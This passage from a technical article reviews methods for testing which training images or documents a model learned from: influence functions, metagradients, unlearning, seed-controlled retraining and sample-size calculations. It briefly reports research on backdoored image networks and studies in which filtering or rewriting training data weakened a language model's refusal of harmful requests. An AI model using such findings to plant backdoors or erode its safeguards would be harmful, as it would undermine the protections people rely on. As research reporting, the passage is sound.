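After fine-tuning on 20 pictures, almost half of the difference remained, and accuracy had fallen even on pictures without a patch. With a pattern planted in CIFAR-10 pictures, the difference grew from 5.6 to about 11 percentage points. But fine-tuning on 20 cleaned pictures did weaken a planted backdoor, a pattern that makes a network give an answer chosen by an attacker. The backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.9% to 13.2%. These results show that a brief update can leave a shortcut in place. However, fine-tuning was a baseline for the paper's own repair method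 and used only 10 or 20 pictures, so longer training on the full training set might erase more.

Statisticians have saved computation in a similar way when measuring the importance of input variables. The usual method is to drop a variable and refit the model. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance* (Gao and colleagues, 2022) instead drops the variable and briefly updates the network already trained on all the variables.

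Persistence does less harm there than in a training-region test, because a dropped variable is missing from the test data too, so any weight left over from it does not affect the prediction. In case 3 of the two-feature model, ten further steps bring the first weight to 1.316, close to its refitted value of 1.333. If the second feature is also missing from the test point (1, 2), the prediction is 1.316, almost the same as after refitting. If the test point is intact, the old second weight still contributes to the prediction, which is 1.950.

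### A single gradient step

The smallest possible update is one training step on one masked image. The experimenter computes the gradient g of the loss on that image, takes a step of size η from the finished weights, and measures how much the loss on the test image changes. If g_t is the gradient of the test loss, the change is approximately

−η · (g_t · g).

Each measurement takes only a moment, so thousands are practical. Bacha and George used this procedure to check their maps.

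A single step shows whether learning from this version of the image now would help or harm the test answer, but not what the network learned from the image during the original training. The last layer's gradient is proportional to the network's error, which is 0.01 for the correct class if the network already gives that class a probability of 0.99. A step on such an image barely changes the weights, even if the network learned a lot from it earlier.

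Masking can also make the training step larger by making the picture harder to classify. If the mask lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.5, the error rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and the last layer's gradient can become up to about 50 times as large if the features keep their size. A step on the masked picture might then change the test loss more than a step on the intact one, even if the mask removed the most useful part. A control mask helps only if it makes the picture about equally hard to classify.

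The result of one step may not hold for longer training either. Wei and colleagues compared scores based on simple gradient products with the results of continued training. The agreement was sometimes high at first but declined as training continued, and it was much lower for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a language model on film-review sentences than for small networks on tabular data. The plain product g_t · g generally agreed better with continued training than the cosine that Bacha and George use for their maps. Wei and colleagues note that their derivation doesn't support dividing by the gradients' lengths, which the cosine requires.

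### What influence functions approximate

Influence functions replace further training with a calculation at the finished weights, using the gradients g_i and g_t and the Hessian H from the ranking formula given earlier. If g_m is the gradient for the masked version of training image i, and n the number of training images, masking the image changes the test loss by approximately

−(1/n) · g_t · H⁻¹ (g_m − g_i).

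The formula also works with training pixels. If J is the matrix of derivatives of g_i with respect to the pixels, and δ is the change in pixel values, then J·δ can replace g_m − g_i. This scores every pixel at once, but it treats the full mask as if it were a very small change.

In case 1 of the two-feature model, masking caused a fall of 0.8, but the pixel version predicted a rise of 0.48. The version with the exact masked gradient predicts a fall of 0.16, which is in the right direction but only a fifth of the true size. The prediction is too small because H still includes the point that the mask will empty, and that point contributes four fifths of the relevant entry in H.

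For a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, H would have about 120 trillion entries and occupy roughly 500 terabytes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* reviews two common ways to avoid storing it. LiSSA approximates the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient through repeated updates, often thousands, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices.

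Even with a good approximation of H, influence functions often disagree with actual retraining. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the disagreement into five parts. The first arises because the formula describes a small move away from the finished weights, whereas retraining from scratch starts elsewhere and can settle on different weights that fit the data equally well. The second comes from damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of H to give it a usable inverse and has the same effect as penalising any move away from the finished weights. The third arises because the formula assumes that training reached its minimum, which it usually hasn't. The fourth comes from treating a curved response as a straight line, and the fifth from approximating the calculation with H⁻¹.

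In the neural networks Bae and colleagues tested, the starting point, damping and unfinished training caused most of the disagreement. They conclude that influence functions are a good estimate of a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it directly, they continue training from the finished weights with an objective that raises the loss on the removed example but penalises changes in the weights and in the network's outputs on the training data. The PBRF measures how the finished model would behave if it got worse on that example and otherwise stayed about the same.

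| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

*Correlation between influence estimates and the change in test loss under three procedures, on images of handwritten digits, from Bae and colleagues.*

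Bae and colleagues removed 20 training examples in each experiment, one at a time. With 20 points, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.44 in either direction, so most of the values in the first two columns are compatible with no relation. The PBRF values are clearly not due to chance. When they removed more examples at once, the straight-line error and the part due to the starting point both rose sharply. This suggests that influence functions may be poor at predicting the effect of masking a watermark in hundreds of pictures.

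Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence functions differently, using their retrained language models. After finding which sentences had taught a model a property, they tested whether three influence methods ranked those sentences highly. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant to the test sentence, but they didn't always have the property. For images, this suggests that a training picture can score highly because of something that merely appears alongside the region under test.

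### Differentiating through the whole training run

Influence functions use only the final weights, so they don't account for the training steps that produced them. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compute derivatives through every step of training. These derivatives, called metagradients, measure how a trained model's output changes with something set before training, such as the step size or the weight given to each training example.

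Each training step turns the current weights into the next ones, so a program can use the chain rule to work backwards from the final output and add up the effect of the chosen quantity at each step. Doing this directly requires storing the intermediate results of the whole run, which would take terabytes even for a toy network that recognizes handwritten digits. REPLAY, an algorithm from Engstrom and colleagues, saves the state of training at only a few points and reruns the steps between them as needed. For T training steps and a user-chosen number k, it stores on the order of k · log_k(T) states and takes about as much computation as 1 + log_k(T) training runs. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, that means about 40 stored states and the computation of five runs.

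The definition covers any continuous quantity, including training pixels. In principle, one calculation could produce the derivative of one test output with respect to each of the 154 million pixel values in the CIFAR-10 training set. These derivatives would account for a region's effect on the early layers, which methods like DualXDA leave out.

Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training often gives infinite or otherwise unhelpful metagradients, because tiny changes in the setup change the outcome erratically. They therefore adjust the training procedure to make it smoother. An experimenter who wants to explain an existing network, trained in the ordinary way, may have to explain a smoother version of it instead. A metagradient is also a derivative, so like the pixel version of influence, it can be badly wrong about the effect of a full mask.

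*MAGIC* applies REPLAY to the weights of training examples to predict how one particular model would have turned out on different data. It fixes the random starting weights and the order of the images, so the output depends only on the data. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, retrained a ResNet-9 under these fixed conditions, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, it was 0.97.

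These results concern scoring and removing whole examples, not pixels. An experimenter could adapt the method to regions without differentiating with respect to pixels. They would add a masked copy of each picture to the training set with a weight of 0, in the same batch as the intact picture, and calculate the effect of shifting weight from the intact picture to the copy. This avoids treating the mask as a small change in pixel values, though the shift in weight is still large. In case 1, the calculation would again give a fall of 0.16 instead of 0.8, so the experimenter would need to retrain the network to check the result.

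### Unlearning in image generators

For image generators, unlearning can be used instead of retraining from scratch. It means adjusting a finished model so that it loses a particular item. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) look for the training images without which a generator could not have produced a given picture. Unlearning each training image in turn would take far too long, so they make the model unlearn the generated picture once, then measure how much the loss has risen on each training image.

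Influence functions show why this reversal is reasonable. H is symmetric, so g_t · H⁻¹ g_i equals g_i · H⁻¹ g_t. For small changes, a training image therefore affects the generated picture as much as the picture affects the training image.

Simply raising the loss on the picture would damage the model's ability to produce unrelated images, so Wang and colleagues penalise changes to weights that matter for the rest of the training data. They update only a small set of weights that connect the words of a caption with parts of the image, and sometimes one update is enough.

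To check the scores, they removed the top-ranked images from a collection of about 100,000 captioned photographs, retrained the generator from scratch, and tested whether it could still produce the picture from the same caption and random noise. They had to retrain separately for each combination of picture and attribution method. Their method identified influential images better than earlier methods, including those based on influence functions.

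The scores apply to whole training images. But the loss is a sum of squared errors over positions in a compressed version of the image, so one could map where in a training image the loss rose. The map would show which parts the model had lost, but these might not be the parts it learned from to produce the picture. To find out, one would still have to mask those parts and retrain.

### Choosing a procedure

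For a fine-tuned classifier whose training procedure is available, fine-tuning again is usually the best main test, because it repeats the process that produced the original model and takes little compute. Continued training can add evidence about the particular network, mainly when the answer changes. Calculated substitutes for retraining are more useful for choosing which regions to retrain on than for replacing it.

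| Question | Procedure | What a result of "no effect" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does training from random weights need the region to produce this answer? | Retraining from scratch | The original model may have used the region anyway |
| Does fine-tuning need the region, given this pretraining? | Fine-tuning again from the same pretrained weights | Pretraining may already have taught the feature |
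| How easily does the finished model change when the region is masked? | Continued training, compared with a run on unmasked data | The model may have kept what it learned from the region |
| Would one more step on this masked image help or harm the test answer? | Single gradient step | The region may have mattered earlier in training |
| How would the finished model respond if it had to stay close to its present weights and outputs? | Influence function | A full mask or a longer retraining may have a larger effect |
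| How would this particular training run have ended with slightly different pixels? | Metagradient | A full mask is a large change |
| Which training images does a generator lose along with one of its pictures? | Unlearning the picture | A part of an image may matter even if the loss on the whole image hardly rises |

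## Why the retrained model differs and how to control for it

Chance makes a retrained network differ from the original model even when nothing is masked. Masking adds a second difference through compensation, in which a network that cannot learn from one region learns more from others. Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of chance but not of compensation, because every network in the average may have compensated in the same way.

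### Chance differences between runs

Two training runs can differ even when they share a seed. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding of the last digits. Each training step builds on the one before, so these differences can grow until they change the model's prediction on a borderline image.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh compared the size of such chance differences with the effect of changing the data. They trained small networks on 150 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, left out one image at a time, and recorded how the loss changed on each of 900 test images. They did the same with 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. For each version of the data, they trained ten networks and saved each at five points near the end of training.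 In one series they varied the starting weights, and in another they kept the starting weights fixed and varied only the order of the images.

For each pair of a training image and a test image, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if leaving out the training image had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

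| What varied between runs | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Order of the images | 0.025 | 0.487 |

*Average p-value for the effect of leaving out one training image, from Nguyen and colleagues.*

Most of the effects could not be distinguished from chance, except on the digits with fixed starting weights. The starting weights caused more of the variation than the order of the images did. A well-calibrated test would average 0.5 if there were no effect. The value of 0.692 is higher than that, so these figures are better for comparing settings than as exact probabilities.

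The type of network also mattered. When only the order of the digits varied, adding a third layer raised the average p-value from 0.025 to 0.370. A vision transformer with about as many trainable weights as the three-layer network raised it to 0.786. The transformer's starting weights were also fixed, so fixing them doesn't guarantee clear results. A high p-value can also come from a small effect rather than a lot of noise, and a single digit may matter little to a transformer.

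A few pairs showed consistent effects, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend using attribution only for those. They also found that gradient cosine, the score behind Bacha and George's maps, varied much less between runs than the actual effects did. For the digits, its average p-value was 0.003 when the starting weights varied, compared with 0.331 for retraining. They call this overconfident. Even when every seed gives nearly the same training map, the effect of masking the highlighted region may vary between seeds.

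Mlodozeniec and colleagues are more optimistic about measuring small effects. They trained a small network to predict a property of concrete, retrained it without single training examples, and compared the changes in its output with those predicted by differentiating through the training run. The predicted and actual changes showed almost no correlation in individual runs, but the correlation approached 0.9 when averaged over hundreds of seeds, even though the runs on the full and reduced data did not share seeds. The effects of single examples were therefore real but tiny. Masking a region in hundreds of pictures should usually have a larger effect and so require fewer runs.

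Removing training data can also change how much a model's output varies between runs without changing the average much. In an artificial task with one input and one output, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely shifted the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They also ranked random subsets of two datasets by how much removing each subset changed the average output, and again by how much it changed the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% of their subsets on one dataset and 11% on the other, about what chance would give. An experimenter should therefore report the output of every run as well as the average.

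### Networks that learn another region

Two older methods are designed to cause compensation. In *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017) wanted to outline objects in photographs using only labels such as "dog". A classifier's heatmap is a poor outline because it often covers only the most distinctive part of the object, such as the head.

"Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing" trained a classifier on Pascal VOC and computed a heatmap for each training picture. It then erased the region with the top 20% of heatmap values, filled it with the average colour of the training pictures, and trained again. In a picture of a dog, for example, the new heatmap highlighted the body once the head was erased. The paper repeated this until the classifier no longer trained well, then merged the erased regions into one outline of the object. Networks trained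 on these outlines reached an average overlap of 55.7% with the true outlines on the test set, a record at the time for methods that used only image labels.

In the training-region test, masking the head could therefore have little effect on the answer even if the original model relied mainly on the head. The heatmaps don't show whether the first network was already using the body. It may have used the body too little to reach the threshold for erasing, or the second network may have learned to use the body only after the head was erased.

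Morales, Talavera and Remeseiro (2020), in *Playing to distraction*, used the same idea within a single training run. In about a quarter of the batches, they computed a Grad-CAM heatmap from the network's current weights, blacked out the highest-scoring pixels, and trained on the altered images. They left the other batches intact so that the network would not forget the regions it had learned. On photographs of car and aircraft models, this produced more accurate networks than ordinary training.

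An experimenter who wants to remove a region's influence has to mask it every time the picture appears, because the network would otherwise learn the region from batches where it was left intact. If the original training already included random masking, the original model probably relies on many parts of each object, so masking any one of them is likely to have little effect.

Compensation can also increase or cancel an effect, as in the two-feature model, so an experimenter can't correct for it by multiplying the measured effect by some factor.

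### Removal studies from 2026

Three studies from 2026 found that removing the training data that seem responsible for an output often barely changes it. The studies removed or rewrote whole training examples, or all of one person's work, rather than regions of images, so they are only indirect evidence about masking.

In a July 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits from a chat assistant by filtering its training data. They started from a version of OLMo 3, a seven-billion-parameter language model, that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights on about 25,000 documents and looked for habits such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, or telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they ranked the documents with several attribution methods, removed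 the top 10% or 25%, and fine-tuned again from the same starting point.

For most habits, filtering the fine-tuning data worked no better than removing the same number of random documents. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the documents did not make the model use such phrases less. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned an assistant-like character in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant data would bring it out. In that case, filtering the fine-tuning data could not remove the habits.

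The exception was refusal of harmful requests, which filtering reduced and training on coding problems alone did not increase. When Rosser and Lee added the documents most associated with refusal to the coding problems, the model began to refuse again. This result resembles an insertion test and makes it more likely that the documents caused the change.

In one experiment, which came close to masking part of an example, researchers deleted the bold markers from the training documents but kept the words. The retrained model used bold text just as often. It could have learned to do so before fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show that the published model learned nothing from the markers.

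Rosser and Lee also tested their methods on a behavior with a known source. They mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. The risky advice made the model give harmful answers on other subjects too. For each method, they then removed 6,000 documents selected by that method and retrained the model.

| How they chose the 6,000 documents | Share of risky advice removed | Harmful answers |
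|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of changes in internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Linear classifier on internal activity | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Another language model's judgement | 97.3% | 0.0% |

*Results of removing half the training documents, from Rosser and Lee.*

The methods can therefore work when a specific part of the data causes the behaviour, but incomplete removal may leave much of the behaviour in place. After EK-FAC removed 71% of the risky advice, the model still gave about two thirds as many harmful answers as before. Choosing documents by the similarity of changes in internal activity removed slightly less of the advice (68%), but the model then gave only half as many harmful answers as it did with EK-FAC. Which documents remain may therefore matter, though chance could also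 explain part of the difference. Similarly, masking most copies of a watermark may not remove most of its effect.

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. They asked how much a generated picture would change if one unit of training data had been missing, where a unit was a single image, all images of one person, or all works by one artist. They called the largest such change the picture's counterfactual radius.

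One way to avoid retraining for every unit of training data is to build a generator from many components, each trained on a different part of the data, and average their outputs. Each unit is used to train a different combination of components, so switching off those components removes its influence. The remaining components don't change, so the comparison includes no new training noise. This works only for a generator built this way from the start.

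Across 24 generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the average radius shrank as the training set grew. In one example, Dai and Gifford trained a generator on 50,000 artworks and found that one of its pictures most resembled an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works from the training set left the picture largely unchanged. With a generator trained on only 1,336 artworks, removing the works of the closest match's painter changed the picture significantly.

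To check that the components had not caused this result, they also trained 1,282 ordinary generators from scratch on sets of 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time. The changes were again smaller with the larger set. The decline remained when they removed a fixed fraction of the data, so it did not occur only because one unit makes up less of a larger set.

If removing a piece of training data leaves the output unchanged, the model may still have learned from that piece, because other data can be redundant with it. In the two-feature model with 500 copies of a training point, masking one copy changes almost nothing, although the copies together supply the whole prediction. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) quotes Dai as saying that if the output stays the same without a piece of data, that piece did not affect the output, which is too strong as a claim about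 what a model learned. Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy explains their results. They also point out that their findings concern one unit at a time and don't rule out attributing a picture to a larger group of images.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to find training examples that should make a language model more or less likely to decline unanswerable questions. They then compared the effects of deleting these examples, doubling their weight, and rewriting the responses while keeping the questions. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order, and they also applied each change to randomly chosen examples.

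In four language models, deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, while rewriting them had clear effects in the intended direction. The same thing happened in one model when Luo and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests.

| Change to the selected examples | Chosen by influence | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
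| Responses rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |
| Responses rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |

*Scores on HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, from Luo and colleagues. The influence functions predicted that the original examples would encourage refusal. The score with no change was 0.841, and higher is safer.*

Deleting the influential examples lowered the score less than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight, which should have raised the score, lowered it. Rewriting their responses to discourage refusal halved the score. Rewriting random examples also lowered it, to 0.631, so part of the drop came from the new responses themselves.

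A large effect from rewriting examples shows that they are effective for teaching the model something new, but not that the original model learned its behaviour from them. The same is true of a fill that adds new information. Moving the red squares from the sheep pictures to the cow pictures, for example, would probably change the answers a lot, but that change would mainly measure what the model learned from the new squares. Masking keeps the label and removes only part of the input, so its effect could fall anywhere between deletion and rewriting.

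### The control runs

Control runs with nothing masked show how much the output varies by chance and whether the original model's answer is typical. Experimenters should also use these runs as the baseline for measuring the effect of masking. If they compare the masked runs with the original model alone, that one network's random deviation stays in the result, however many masked runs there are.

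People usually investigate images that the original model got wrong, which makes it easier to mistake the effect of retraining for the effect of masking. Suppose that networks trained on the unmasked data give a certain sheep image an average output of +0.2, which means "sheep", but the original model happened to give −0.4 and answered "cow". If masking has no effect, networks retrained on the masked data will also average +0.2. Masking would then seem to have corrected the mistake, but retraining without masking would give the same average.

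Runs with matched random masks show how much of the effect comes from masking itself. The experimenter can draw a new position for the control mask with each seed, so that the result doesn't depend on one unlucky position. Rosser and Lee used random removals as a similar control. When they removed increasing numbers of documents to reduce two-sided answers, such answers became less common, but removing random documents reduced them just as much.

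Each retrained network's overall accuracy also needs to be checked. In one of Rosser and Lee's runs, removing documents seemed to reduce references to ethical theories. But they found that the run had failed to turn the model into a proper assistant, and the model scored like the untuned one on the other habits too. An image network could similarly give a different answer on the test sheep because it trained badly.

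Shared seeds reduce the noise by giving a test run and its control run the same starting weights, image order and random crops. Masking makes this easy because it leaves the number of images unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues had to keep the missing image in its batch with a weight of zero so that the two runs stayed matched. The experimenter still needs many such pairs, each with a different seed, because a single seed gives the result for only one starting point.

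Masking several regions jointly can reveal compensation. In the earlier example, every training sheep had both a red square and a wooden fence, and the test sheep had neither. With invented outputs, the results could look like this:

| Masked in the training pictures | Sheep logit minus cow logit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.5 | |
| Red squares | −1.4 | +0.1 |
| Fences | −1.5 | 0 |
| Red squares and fences | +1.8 | +3.3 |

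*Invented averages over many seeds.*

Either shortcut is enough to cause the mistake, so only masking both corrects it. The joint mask covers more of each picture, so it needs a control mask of the same total size. The experimenter can search for an unsuspected second region by retraining the network with the first region masked and computing new training maps from it, much as adversarial erasing does. These maps describe the retrained network, so the second region is only a candidate for what the original model used.

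The number of combinations doubles with each added region, so five regions have 32. A smaller design takes 12 sets of runs: one with nothing masked, one with all five regions masked, five with only one region masked, and five with only one region visible. This would find any single region that is necessary or sufficient, though it could miss some interactions between two or three regions.

The last control tests the original model directly, without retraining. The experimenter adds the suspected feature to intact test images, for example by pasting a red square onto the test sheep. If the original model then changes its answer from "cow" to "sheep", it responds to the square. Pasting a blue square of the same size shows whether any conspicuous patch would have the same effect. Repeating this on hundreds of test images gives a far more reliable result than testing one.

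Repeating the direct check on the retrained networks can show where the model learned to respond to the square, which the check on the original model can't. If networks respond to a pasted square only when they were trained with the squares visible rather than masked, the response came from the training squares. Measuring the response as the difference between a network's outputs with and without the pasted square removes some of the noise, because the seed affects both outputs. The check works best for features that people can add without changing much else in the picture, which would be hard with a woolly texture or a different pose.

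### The number of runs

Suppose the output on the test image has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 logits from run to run, and the experimenter wants to detect an effect of d = 0.3. These figures are invented. Each pair consists of one test run and one control run, and ρ is the correlation between their outputs across seeds. The difference within a pair has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the required number of pairs is

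n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2σ²(1 − ρ) / d².

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For independent runs, ρ is 0 and the formula gives 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.09 = 43.6, so the experimenter needs 44 pairs. If shared seeds produce a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to a fifth and 9 pairs are enough.

| Effect in logits | Independent runs | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
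|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 393 | 197 | 79 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 22 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 6 | 3 |

*Pairs of runs needed for a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.5 logits.*

The formula assumes normally distributed differences and a known standard deviation. The experimenter has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs, which adds about two pairs to the smallest sample sizes, so 9 pairs become 11. The correlation is also unknown in advance. Shared seeds may help little if the runs drift apart early in training. A pilot of about ten pairs gives a rough idea of whether the seeds help.

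A measured effect near zero may not mean that there is no effect. By the same calculation, with 9 pairs and a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.21 logits to either side of the measured average. If that average is 0.05, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.26, so an effect of 0.3 is unlikely, but the experimenter can't conclude that the effect is zero. It helps to decide before the runs what range of effects would be too small to matter, and to claim that there is no effect only if the whole interval lies within that range.

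### Conclusions about the original model

If the effect of masking a region exceeds the variation among the controls, this shows that the training procedure gives a different answer without the region's content. If the effect is also consistent across runs, the original model probably depended on that content too. Suppose all 20 unmasked networks answer "cow", as the original model did, and masking the squares changes the answer to "sheep" in all 20 matching runs. Then the share of seeds that would not give this result is probably below 14%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

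If the seed of the original run is known, the experimenter can also repeat that run with the region masked. The result may still depend on chance, because any change to the pictures can alter the course of training. Repeating the run with many different control masks shows how much irrelevant changes affect the answer. If the answer changes with the test mask but with almost none of the control masks, that is fairly direct evidence about how the original model arrived at its answer.

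Finding no effect supports a weaker conclusion, as in Hooker and colleagues' defence of ROAR. It shows that the training procedure can produce about the same answer without the region, to within the precision of the runs. The original model may still have used the region, since the retrained network could have learned the same thing from another copy of it, from a different feature or during pretraining.

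Adding the feature to test images helps to decide between these explanations:

| Effect of masking and retraining | Original model responds to the added feature | What one can say about the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It uses the feature, and probably learned to do so at least partly from the masked region |
| Yes | No | The region may have affected it in some other way, or it may not be typical of the procedure |
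| No | Yes | It uses the feature, but other data or other features can lead to the same answer |
| No | No | There is no evidence that it used the feature, though a small effect remains possible |

In the example with the fence, an original model that had learned the square would answer "sheep" if someone pasted a square onto the test picture, while one that had learned the fence would respond to an added fence instead. Retraining would give the same result in both cases, so only the test on the original model can distinguish them.

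## Reading a result: the 2025 CIFAR-10 experiment

Bacha and George tested their heatmaps by taking one training step on a masked image and measuring how the loss on a test image changed. The results favour the heatmaps, but they don't show that the network learned its answers from the highlighted regions.

### The procedure

Bacha and George trained a small convolutional network for ten passes over 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set and held out the other 5,000 images. They drew 50 test images at random. For each one, they used gradient cosine to find the 20 most helpful held-out images, which gave 1,000 pairs of held-out and test images.

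For each pair, they computed the smoothed heatmap of the held-out picture, kept the top k% of its pixels, and replaced the rest with the dataset mean. In a control version of the same picture, they kept a random k% instead. They took one gradient step on each version, with a step size of 0.001, and recorded how much the loss on the test image changed. A negative change means the step helped. If the heatmaps mark the right pixels, a step on the top pixels should lower the test loss more than a step on random ones.

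### The results

| Pixels kept | Random pixels | Top pixels | Gap (top minus random) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.0829 | −0.1560 | −0.0730 | −0.1163 to −0.0298 |
| 20% | +0.0831 | −0.0782 | −0.1613 | −0.2149 to −0.1077 |
| 30% | +0.0739 | −0.0422 | −0.1161 | −0.1644 to −0.0678 |
| 40% | +0.0504 | −0.0523 | −0.1027 | −0.1466 to −0.0589 |
| 50% | −0.0086 | −0.0661 | −0.0576 | −0.1002 to −0.0150 |
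| 60% | −0.0312 | −0.0857 | −0.0545 | −0.0958 to −0.0133 |
| 70% | −0.0786 | −0.0995 | −0.0208 | −0.0572 to +0.0155 |
| 100% | −0.2175 | −0.2175 | 0 | |

*Average change in test loss after one step on the masked picture, from Bacha and George.*

At 20%, a step on the top pixels lowered the test loss by 0.078, while a step on random pixels raised it by 0.083. The gap is −0.161, with an interval from −0.215 to −0.108. Lowering the loss by 0.161 would raise a correct-class probability of 0.50 to about 0.59. At 70% the interval includes zero, and at 100% both versions contain the whole image, so the gap must be zero.

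The top pixels did better than random ones at every size from 10 to 60%, which is evidence that the heatmaps contain information about which pixels would help. The rows all come from the same network, so they are not independent confirmations.

The gap also varies widely between pairs. For 1,000 pairs, the interval at 20% implies a standard deviation of about 0.86, more than five times the average gap. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, the top pixels would have beaten the random ones in only 57% of pairs. The result therefore supports the heatmaps on average but provides little evidence about any single heatmap.

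### How the masks affect the result

Bacha and George expected the gap to shrink as they kept more pixels, and it did from 20% upwards. The changes in loss behind the gap are harder to explain. Keeping the top 10% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.156, but keeping the top 50% lowered it by only 0.066, although the top 50% includes all of the top 10%. Keeping the whole picture instead of the top 70% more than doubled the reduction in loss, although it added only the pixels the heatmap ranks lowest. Keeping random pixels lowered the loss at 10% but raised it at 20 to 40%. This pattern suggests that the grey fill itself has an effect.

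Some of the benefit at 10% may come from the label. The most helpful pictures usually have the same label as the test image. Let f and f_t be the features that the last layer receives from the masked picture and the test image, and let p_c be the probability the network gives the masked picture's label. Ignoring constant terms, one step of size η on the last layer raises the test image's logit for that label by

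η · (1 − p_c) · (f · f_t)

and lowers the other logits if f · f_t is positive. In many image networks the features can't be negative, so this part of the step usually helps whichever pixels remain. It can even help more when the mask makes the picture hard to recognise, because p_c is then low. A row for 0%, with a step on a completely grey picture that keeps its label, would show how much of the benefit comes from the label and the fill alone.

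The harm from random pixels at 20 to 40% probably comes from changes to the earlier layers. Scattered coloured dots on grey don't look like any photograph the network has seen. In the ROAR experiments, networks retrained on such pictures learned to classify them well, but one step is too little to learn this.

The comparison may therefore be biased against random pixels. They are scattered, while the selected pixels may form clusters that preserve edges and texture. The bird pictures showed how much the shape of a mask can matter. A better control would shift or flip the heatmap's mask to keep equally clustered pixels elsewhere in the picture. Another would use the same training picture's heatmap for a different test image. This would also test whether the heatmaps are specific to the test image, since Bacha and George illustrated that specificity with only a few examples.

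One version of a picture may also produce a larger step than the other. Scaling every step to move the weights the same distance would remove this difference.

### The number of independent observations

The 1,000 pairs share 50 test images, and the 20 gaps for one test image may be similar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in reading tests with several questions about each passage. If the scores within a passage are perfectly correlated, each passage counts as only one observation, and a confidence interval calculated as if the scores were independent is too narrow.

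Comparing top and random pixels within each pair doesn't solve the problem. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* examines experiments in which every group receives both treatments, as every test image does here. If the effect varies between groups, even slightly, an analysis that ignores the grouping produces too many false positives.

If the gaps of the 20 pairs for each test image have a correlation of r, the interval should be wider by a factor of √(1 + 19r), which is 1.7 when r is 0.1. The interval at 20% would reach zero at a correlation of about 0.42, those at 30% and 40% at about 0.25, the one at 10% at 0.10, and those at 50% and 60% at about 0.04. The findings at 20 to 40% are therefore fairly robust, but those at 10%, 50% and 60% could easily disappear.

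A simple remedy is to average the 20 gaps for each test image and analyse the 50 averages. The resulting interval would still be rough, since *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### One step compared with retraining

Bacha and George list among their contributions that they validated the method "by masking training images and retraining". But they took only one gradient step, which measures how training on a region would change the finished network, and the masked images were not in its training set. Held-out images have the advantage that their gradients are less likely to be tiny, but they can't have contributed to the network's answers.

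The experiment also covers only helpful pictures, whereas Bacha and George use harmful ones, such as the photograph of a dog and a sheep, to explain mistakes. The same procedure could test harmful pictures, for which a step on the highlighted pixels should raise the test loss more than a step on control pixels.

Keeping the top pixels also tests something different from removing them, as Cai and colleagues point out for ordinary heatmaps. Keeping them tests whether the heatmap marks influential pixels, while removing them tests whether it marks all the relevant ones.

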